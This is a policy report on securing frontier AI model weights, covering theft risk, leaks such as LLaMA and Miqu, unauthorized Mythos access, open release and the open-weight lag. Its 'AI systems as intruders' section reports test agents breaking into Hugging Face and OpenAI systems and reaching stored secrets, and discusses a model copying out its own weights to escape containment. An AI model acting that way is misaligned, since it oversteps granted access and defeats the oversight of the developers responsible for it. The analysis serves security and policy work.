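Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent similar letters at the end of September. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for a description of their defences. Khanna argued that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to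 Alper's request for comment.

### What the lack of known cases shows

A developer may never learn that its weights were stolen, because copying leaves the original intact. A developer that does find out may have reasons to keep quiet. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

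A short public record of thefts is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights, because a state's theft may well stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that states had stolen frontier weights three times and that each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public. The probability that none had become public would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If each theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, that probability would be only 0.1%. A short record is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen weights for extortion or open sale, because their victims and customers find out.

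Chinese companies put much effort into learning from the outputs of American models. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, named this practice and access to American computing power as the main reasons for their rapid progress. A company that already had the weights would have less need to send the model millions of questions, so this effort also suggests that stolen frontier weights are not circulating widely among Chinese developers. An intelligence agency could still have stolen weights and kept them for its own use to avoid exposure.

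The record also comes from a period when models were less valuable. A state that decided a 2023 model was not worth a major operation might decide differently about one that can carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. RAND stresses that states with existing hacking infrastructure can mount another operation for much less than a newcomer could, so the decision may depend more on the target's value than on the expense.

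The difficulty of detecting theft also limits deterrence, because a government can punish a theft only if it discovers it and identifies the culprit. When more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible projects for *AI Security Priorities*, they gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

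### AI systems as intruders

RAND defined its attacker classes when a sophisticated intrusion took skilled people weeks or months. AI agents can now do some of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and digital keys).

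The breach shows that AI agents can get through the defences of two technology companies, one of them a frontier developer, without a person directing each step. The agents are not known to have taken any weights, so the breach does not show that AI can complete a theft of this kind.

Cheaper labour would let attackers try more often. RAND's scores are for a single operation, but RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one succeeding (1 − 0.98^50). The real gain would be smaller, because attempts on the same system are not independent and a defence that stops the first may stop the rest.

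AI may also give criminals abilities that RAND attributed mainly to states, such as access to many software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Thiergart mentions that by May 2025 somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Complexity also gives less protection than it used to. OpenAI's shared code store was so dense that it may once have deterred intruders, according to NDTV, but an AI agent can search it. RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, so as attackers improve, a developer has to add measures to stay at the same level.

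Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. They also have an early advantage, since a developer has its newest model before anyone outside does. It is unclear whether this makes up for how much the tools help attackers, and the answer may differ between developers. A company that uses its models to find flaws but is slow to repair them gains little.

The breach also raises the possibility that a model could take its own weights. The model would need access to the file, a way to send it out, and hardware elsewhere to run on. The hardware would be the easiest of these to get, since a few chips would be enough for a single copy. Most users' access does not let a model read its own weights. But developers increasingly use models to write code and operate computer systems, and a model doing that work on the developer's own infrastructure may have permissions similar to a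 trusted engineer's.

Thiergart therefore wants developers to treat models as a new kind of insider threat. Many defences against human insiders would also help against models, including restricted interfaces and caps on outbound traffic. Other measures, such as background checks and threats of prosecution, would have no effect on a model. Thiergart doubts that any system could indefinitely contain an AI far more intelligent than humans, but hopes that containment would allow time to find better solutions.

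In *AI Security Priorities*, participants ranked research on how AI systems might attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. Grassley and Banks asked the nine companies what they would tell the government if a model tried to copy out its weights. Such an escape could be worse than theft by humans in one respect, because there might be no person or government holding the copy to negotiate with.

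### Whether better security encourages a race

One objection to strong weight security is that it makes winning a race to advanced AI more valuable and losing more frightening, because the winner can keep its lead. If the loser can easily steal the winner's model, the loser will soon catch up, so neither side has as much reason to rush.

In a simple model of the effect, let V be the value to a state of having the technology alone, L the value of being without it while a rival has it, and S the value when both have it. If the loser steals the weights with probability q, the winner can expect (1 − q)V + qS and the loser (1 − q)L + qS. The difference between winning and losing is (1 − q)(V − L), so cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 20% would quadruple it.

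The argument is sound if there are only two competitors and the thief is always the one losing the race. But if one state can steal a model's weights, other states and eventually criminal groups may be able to steal them too. Somebody must then persuade or compel each new holder to use the model safely. Two governments might agree to limit a technology that only they have, but they would find it much harder to include ten others, some of whom deny having it.

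Poor security can also push developers to hurry. A developer that expects its model to be stolen within months has less reason to spend those months on safety tests, since a thief could run the model without doing them. If the weights are secure, a developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. It may choose not to, especially if governments believe that a small lead would give them lasting dominance.

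A state that can't steal a rival's model may try to damage it instead. Thiergart expects states to have growing incentives to sabotage each other's AI projects as competition tightens. Many of the measures that prevent theft would also make sabotage harder.

Training controls can manage racing better than theft. A state that races harder needs more chips and larger clusters, which the controls cover, whereas theft bypasses them. The racing effect is a weak reason to leave the weights exposed, but it does support combining weight security with limits on training, especially if the side with secure weights is also in the lead.

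## Leaks through people and partners who hold the weights

Developers also give weights to organisations that run, sell or study their models. The weights leak if someone who legitimately received them passes them on or exposes them. One employee of a customer can cause a leak without any hacking.

### Who holds a copy

Cloud companies are important holders of weights, alongside the developer's own researchers and engineers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, once a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running it into an account that AWS operates and the developer can't access. AWS has one such account per developer in each region where it offers Bedrock. The copies must include the weights, since the model couldn't answer customers without them, so the developer depends on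 AWS to protect the weights.

Some government customers run a model on their own hardware. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. OpenAI had described the plan in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* as a joint effort with Microsoft to serve researchers at three laboratories. A copy of the weights must therefore be at Los Alamos, although the scientists who use the model may not be able to read the file.

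Most business customers use the model on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and have no copy of the weights. Contractors and outside evaluators, who test models for faults and dangers, usually do too. But some outsiders do receive copies, and two such cases led to the best-known leaks of weights.

### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would license the models for noncommercial use and approve applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Approved researchers could download the weights.

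On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, somebody posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user then mocked the application process by proposing to add the link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA had become the most powerful language model the public could download.

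Meta could no longer withdraw the model, but it could ask websites to remove copies and links. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to take down a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent believed most of the copies also infringed. The notice had no effect on the torrent, and its legal basis was open to dispute. A GitHub user set out to contest it on the ground that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data.

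In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered hosted access, or letting researchers run the model in Meta's own restricted environment. They conceded that having the full model allows research that closed systems make harder. Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness and, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), said it would continue its open research practices.

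Current compute thresholds would not have covered LLaMA. By the six-operations rule, training the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighteenth of the EU's threshold. Even so, the leak affected the debate about compute. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote the following Monday that policy discussions were moving towards controlling both the spread of models and the computers that train them.

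### Miqu, 2024

The French company Mistral gave some early customers a model it had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files labelled miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. He blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer.

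Mensch described the leaked copy as an old model, quantised and watermarked. Quantising means storing each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. The three files on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page ranged from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly three to six bits per weight. A one-gigabit connection could transfer the largest in under seven minutes. One commenter in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* thread reported running the model on a $30-a-month rented server with no AI chip and getting answers to short prompts in less than a minute.

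The model was old for Mistral but still good compared with what was publicly available. In users' tests, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. These tests were informal and took place in the first days after the leak, so they are better evidence of interest in the model than of its exact quality.

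A watermark can help a developer identify whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from running that copy. Mistral could have pursued the customer or asked Hugging Face to remove the files. Instead, Mensch commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", and about a year later the files were still there.

Removing them would probably have achieved little after the first few days. Another user had already converted the weights back to a 16-bit format, which doesn't restore the lost precision but makes them easier to modify. Someone else then stacked three overlapping slices of the network's 80 layers into a model with 103 billion weights, as the recipe in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* shows. The stacking required no training run. A developer would have to find each of these derivatives as well.

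### Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it to 11 launch partners and around 40 other organisations so that they could secure their own systems first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) mentions $100 million in usage credits for the programme, which suggests that the partners used a hosted model and did not receive its weights.

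A small group in a private chat channel gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model on the day of the announcement. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It guessed the model's web address using details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI. Its members asked for simple things such as websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice them.

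Bloomberg made this public on 21 April in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

The group had access to the model, but nobody in it is known to have obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore cancel the credentials, move the model to another address, search its logs for what the group had asked, or shut the service down. Meta and Mistral could do none of these things to the leaked copies of their models.

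Anthropic used this kind of control on a larger scale in June, when it disabled some access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to an American export control directive (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco, could still use the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). A developer can choose which users keep access only if they depend on its servers.

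Cutting off access still has limits. The developer must first notice the intruder, and this group apparently kept using Mythos for two weeks. If its members had asked for ways to attack widely used software, they would still have the answers after losing the account. David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also believed that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, and access to the model would not mean that China has the weights.

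### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with a copy of the weights has an independent 5% chance per year of leaking it. Then the probability that none of n holders leaks the weights over t years is 0.95^(n × t). Over two years, that is about 60% for five holders (0.95^10) and about 13% for twenty (0.95^40).

| Organisations holding a copy | No leak in two years, at 5% a year each | No leak in two years, at 1% a year each |
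|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 13% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 37% |

The 5% is invented, and we can't estimate the real rate from a few public cases among an unknown number of holders. The calculation is useful for comparing release plans. A developer that goes from five holders to twenty must cut the risk at each to about 1.3% a year to keep the overall risk the same. It can add any number of hosted customers without adding a holder, as long as the servers stay the same.

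LLaMA could have leaked as quickly as it did even if the typical recipient was quite trustworthy. Meta's announcement did not give the number of recipients, but if there had been a thousand, each with a 5% yearly chance of leaking, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been 63%.

The holders' risks are not independent, because one failure at a shared supplier can expose many of its customers at once. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mythos case back through a chain of suppliers. The group used information from the breach at Mercor, which handled data from several AI companies. Mercor's attackers had entered through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that had allegedly relied on false security credentials from a supplier of its own. Meta suspended its contracts with Mercor after the breach.

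If 5% is the right total annual risk for each holder, the formula understates the chance of containment when leaks share causes. Shared causes tend to cluster leaks, which leaves more years without any. For example, a common supplier might have a 2% chance per year of a failure that exposes every holder, with each holder's own weaknesses bringing its total to 5%. Twenty holders would then have a 28% chance of going two years without a leak, compared with 13% if their risks were independent. If the supplier accounted for the entire 5%, the chance would be 90%, the same as for a single holder.

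The estimate can also be too low. Someone who arrives at 5% by examining each holder separately may overlook the supplier. Including the supplier's 2% would lower the chance that the weights stay secure with twenty holders from 13% to 12%, and the drop would be larger if the supplier were weak. Attackers who target several holders can also raise the risk. A state that fails to get a copy from one holder can try the next, and a method that works against one may work against others, so a holder can be in more danger than its own history suggests. Shared causes are therefore a reason to worry less about a long list of holders only if the estimate for each holder already includes them.

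### Public leaks and secret thefts

A public leak gives the model to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it. It also becomes known quickly, because whoever posts the files wants others to download them. Mistral's chief executive, for example, confirmed the miqu leak within days. Once a leak is known, the developer can test what the model can do and warn people it might harm, and a government can stop assuming that only supervised companies have it.

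A secret theft may give the model to only one actor, who has good reason to keep it exclusive. Fewer people can then misuse it, and most of the population remains under whatever oversight the developer applies. But if the thief is the rival that chip controls are meant to hold back, the theft undermines those controls as much as a public leak would. The government might not know about the theft and could keep planning around a lead it no longer has.

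Public leaks also put legitimate users at a disadvantage. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all" because it was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. People who respected Meta's licence had to apply and wait for a model that others could use immediately by ignoring the licence.

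Leaks can be secret as well. An employee of a cloud host or a customer could quietly sell the file to a single buyer, and the developer might know as little about it as about a successful hack. A watermark would not help until someone found a copy. The buyer could also let the weights leak further. In the illustrative calculation, adding a sixth holder lowers the chance of two years without a further leak from 60% to 54%, even if the buyer guards the copy as carefully as the developer's chosen partners do.

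## Open release by developers

A developer can also publish a model's weights. This ends containment of that model as surely as a theft or a leak does, and it usually breaks no rule.

Suppose a European company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. It notifies the Commission, tests the model, documents the risks, secures the weights against theft, and then puts them on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The AI Act does not forbid publication as such, though the Commission could object that the remaining risks are too high. After release, the company would still be responsible for the model's risks but could do very little to reduce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that monitoring an open model after release is so hard that the Act's voluntary Code of Practice steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation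 and warnings to downstream users. California's SB 53 also leaves developers free to publish.

Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain in July 2025. They found no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model, so one company could freely publish what another had judged too dangerous to release.

Compute thresholds also miss many open models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. It took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. GPT-4 is therefore above the EU's compute threshold, while the much stronger K2.5 is below it. The largest Chinese training runs had reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026,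 according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached California's threshold of 10^26.

Containment also requires every developer capable of building a dangerous model to keep the weights private, since anyone can copy them once one developer publishes them. If ten companies could build a model with some dangerous skill, and each had an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Whether such a model becomes public therefore depends on the least cautious company and on the most permissive country that has a company able to build it.

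### How far open models trail closed ones

The best downloadable models have so far been weaker than the best closed ones. The time they take to catch up, called the open-weight lag, limits how long containment can keep a capability from the public.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the open model scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the resamples.

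That test is generous, since the average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by central estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

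Epoch AI had found that open models lagged closed ones by about three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. It gives two reasons why these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and a model without enough public results gets no score.

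Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The best open model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

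AISI also ran both models on longer exercises in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few, and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to maximize their performance.

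Moonshot launched a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

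K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when directed to and given initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. Neither institute is a regulator, and the assessment was not a condition of release.

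Later measurements have not shown the lag shrinking further. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a September test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These tests differ too much from AISI's to show that the lag has grown since July.

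| Skill | Source | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| Hacking, simulated networks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
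| Hacking, combined index | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | Best tested, September 2026 | About 7 months |

One reason the lag is so short may be distillation from stronger models.

### The lag in a dangerous skill

A regulator worried about a particular danger needs to know when an open model will have the skill that makes it possible. The average lag is a poor guide because models improve faster at some skills than others. On ExploitBench, K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 overall, but both still scored zero on the most serious kind of attack.

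An open model can also have a damaging skill even if its overall ability is months behind the best models. When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix sometimes becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and that each attack needed only one click from the victim. An attacker can therefore use a model weaker than the best, as long as it can build the attack before users receive the update.

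AI models can gain some skills suddenly. AISI built a hardened network called Zero Energy that, unlike its earlier ranges, had no route deliberately included for attackers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test had no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, but the change still came within one model generation. When a skill appears this abruptly, an open model half a generation behind the leading models could either have it or lack it.

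AISI warns that its lag estimate does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3, released in August, was probably not that equivalent. If Barry's estimate of six to seven months is counted back from its release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February.

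Safeguards shorten the lag for an attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards before comparing them with K3, to measure the most each model could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. If the better model refuses a request and the weaker one helps, the weaker one is more useful to the attacker, however many months it trails.

None of these measurements covers biological weapons, and AISI says its results support no conclusions about other skills. Even if the lag in hacking is six months, the lag in designing a pathogen could be much longer or shorter.

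### Why developers publish, and why some stop

A company that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away needs some other return. ChinaTalk describes openness as the way Chinese companies that were behind the frontier won users abroad, giving up revenue in exchange for trust, a known brand and worldwide adoption. Customers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China can run a downloaded model on their own machines, where the developer never sees the data.

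Open models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and 28 cents. Low prices are useful only if the models can do the work, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models reached that point in the summer of 2026. According to the paper, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

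Companies that sell other products, such as chips, can profit from free models. Anyone who runs a model privately needs chips, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia is working with developers to expand access to free models. Governments have also encouraged developers to publish models. Özcan and colleagues cite a senior White House adviser who wanted the United States to lead in open models.

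The same commercial logic leads companies to stop publishing weights once they have a model that customers will pay for. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch scores them at 141 and 150, a larger gap than the average between open and closed models at the time. Meta had published its largest Llama models but offered its new model in April 2026, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 but kept publishing other Qwen models.

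Kembery's expectation that commercial self-interest would keep weights contained therefore holds for some companies some of the time. The incentive is strongest for the leading company, which has the most to lose, and weakest for a company in third or fourth place that needs attention. When such a company releases its weights, its model determines how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

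### China's draft export rules

Most of the leading open models of 2026 are Chinese, so a change in Chinese policy could lengthen the lag for everyone. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit some exports and require a licence for others.

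The licence requirement covers the weights and other core technology of very large or very good models. ChinaTalk explains that a model qualifies if it used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, has more than two trillion weights, or places in the world's top ten on some public ranking. The compute threshold would currently cover no models, but four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the weight threshold. Chinese developers have few chips and often build mixture-of-experts models, which need little training compute for their size, so counting weights covers models that a compute threshold would miss. A developer could avoid the weight threshold by keeping a model just under two trillion weights. The ranking test is vaguer, because the draft does not name a ranking and allows many criteria.

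The draft is lenient towards open release even above the thresholds. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter had registered them. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

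The proposed prohibition may matter more for dangerous skills. It would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ministry's examples include technology that lets an AI write and modify malicious code by itself. The draft offers licences only for restricted technologies, so an automatic licence would presumably not cover a model that falls under the ban. It is hard to say which models those are, because a general-purpose model that is good at programming is usually also good at finding software flaws. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the ministry's aim of ensuring "the safety and controllability" of the technology and its concern about misuse by non-state actors.

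The rules were still a draft in mid-November. The public consultation ran until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg on 17 November, still described the ban as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register exports of any listed technology in advance until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may be meant to cover open release too, because it includes a question about exports made without a contract.

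Several developers have already changed how they release models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

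The draft cannot explain all of this, because Z.ai acted two months before it appeared and Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. The companies also had evidence of misuse. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at a November event that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could do real harm.

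It is also uncertain how much protection the changes give. Z.ai's review did not remove the skill that Lee found in GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson give no test results for the reduced versions of Hy4 and K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive material out of the training data makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but that no method removes the risk completely. A user with the weights can also train a missing skill back in, if that isn't too expensive.

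### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let researchers look inside the network, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which they cannot do through a hosted service. AISI, which warns about the risks of open release, uses open models for some of its safety research. Businesses can adapt an open model to their needs without worrying that its developer will change or retire it.

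The economic benefit of open release is probably large but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open AI models and relied on related evidence. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. One econometric study estimates that open-source software in general will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Neither figure measures how much of the benefit depends on having the most capable models.

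Publishing model weights also limits the power of the few companies with the best models and of the governments that can give them orders. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 after an American directive, but it could have kept using a model whose weights it had downloaded.

Poorer countries depend on open models most. Gomes (2026) begins his argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* with the scarcity of hardware. Only 30 countries host public cloud sites with AI chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity. A country that cannot train a model can still download one and adapt it to its own language and institutions. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance from hosted models fell more than 280-fold in two years, but Gomes replies that a country using them still sends its data abroad to a provider whose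 terms it cannot control. He mostly describes smaller models that run on ordinary servers, so a rule that held back only the strongest models would leave much of this benefit in place.

Defenders sometimes need an open model quickly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. Refusals by American models had reportedly hindered its response. Analysing an attack means handling malicious code, and a safeguard may be unable to tell the victim's questions from the attacker's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

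Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both views can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model during an emergency and most hospitals do not. A developer could also give verified defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the developer would have to choose those defenders in advance, and Anthropic's programme began with about 50 organisations.

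Gomes mainly argues that restriction can make AI use harder to see. People who cannot get a model openly may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, and regulators then lose what oversight they had. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

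These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't show that withholding weights makes things worse. The employees in the survey were using public AI services, and the smugglers were moving chips. Nobody can run a frontier model in secret if its weights have never left the developer. The argument against withholding weights is much stronger when an equivalent model is available elsewhere. If the EU banned its own companies from publishing weights while China did not, Europeans would download Chinese models, and the ban would reduce European influence over open models more than it reduced the danger. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to one country acting alone than to a common rule.

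Defenders of publication can also point out that no release so far has led to widespread catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 but did not take it as proof of safety, because the models are still improving. The attacks CrowdStrike reported have since given a clearer picture of ordinary criminal use.

### Irreversible publication and graded release

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. After publication, the developer cannot take the model back or regain control over who uses it, and licence terms are a weak substitute for that control. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

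Because published weights cannot be recalled, a developer has reason to delay publishing a model if it will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year over a useful life of two years, and has a 10% chance of having an undetected ability that would do 100 units of harm. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 10 units (20 − 0.1 × 100). If the developer instead spends six months on tests that are certain to find the ability, and publishes only if they find nothing, the remaining benefits are 15 units and the expected value rises to 13.5 (0.9 × 15). But if the tests would find the ability only half the time, the expected value is 9.25, which is worse than publishing immediately. With these invented numbers, the tests need to catch about 59% of dangerous models to justify the delay.

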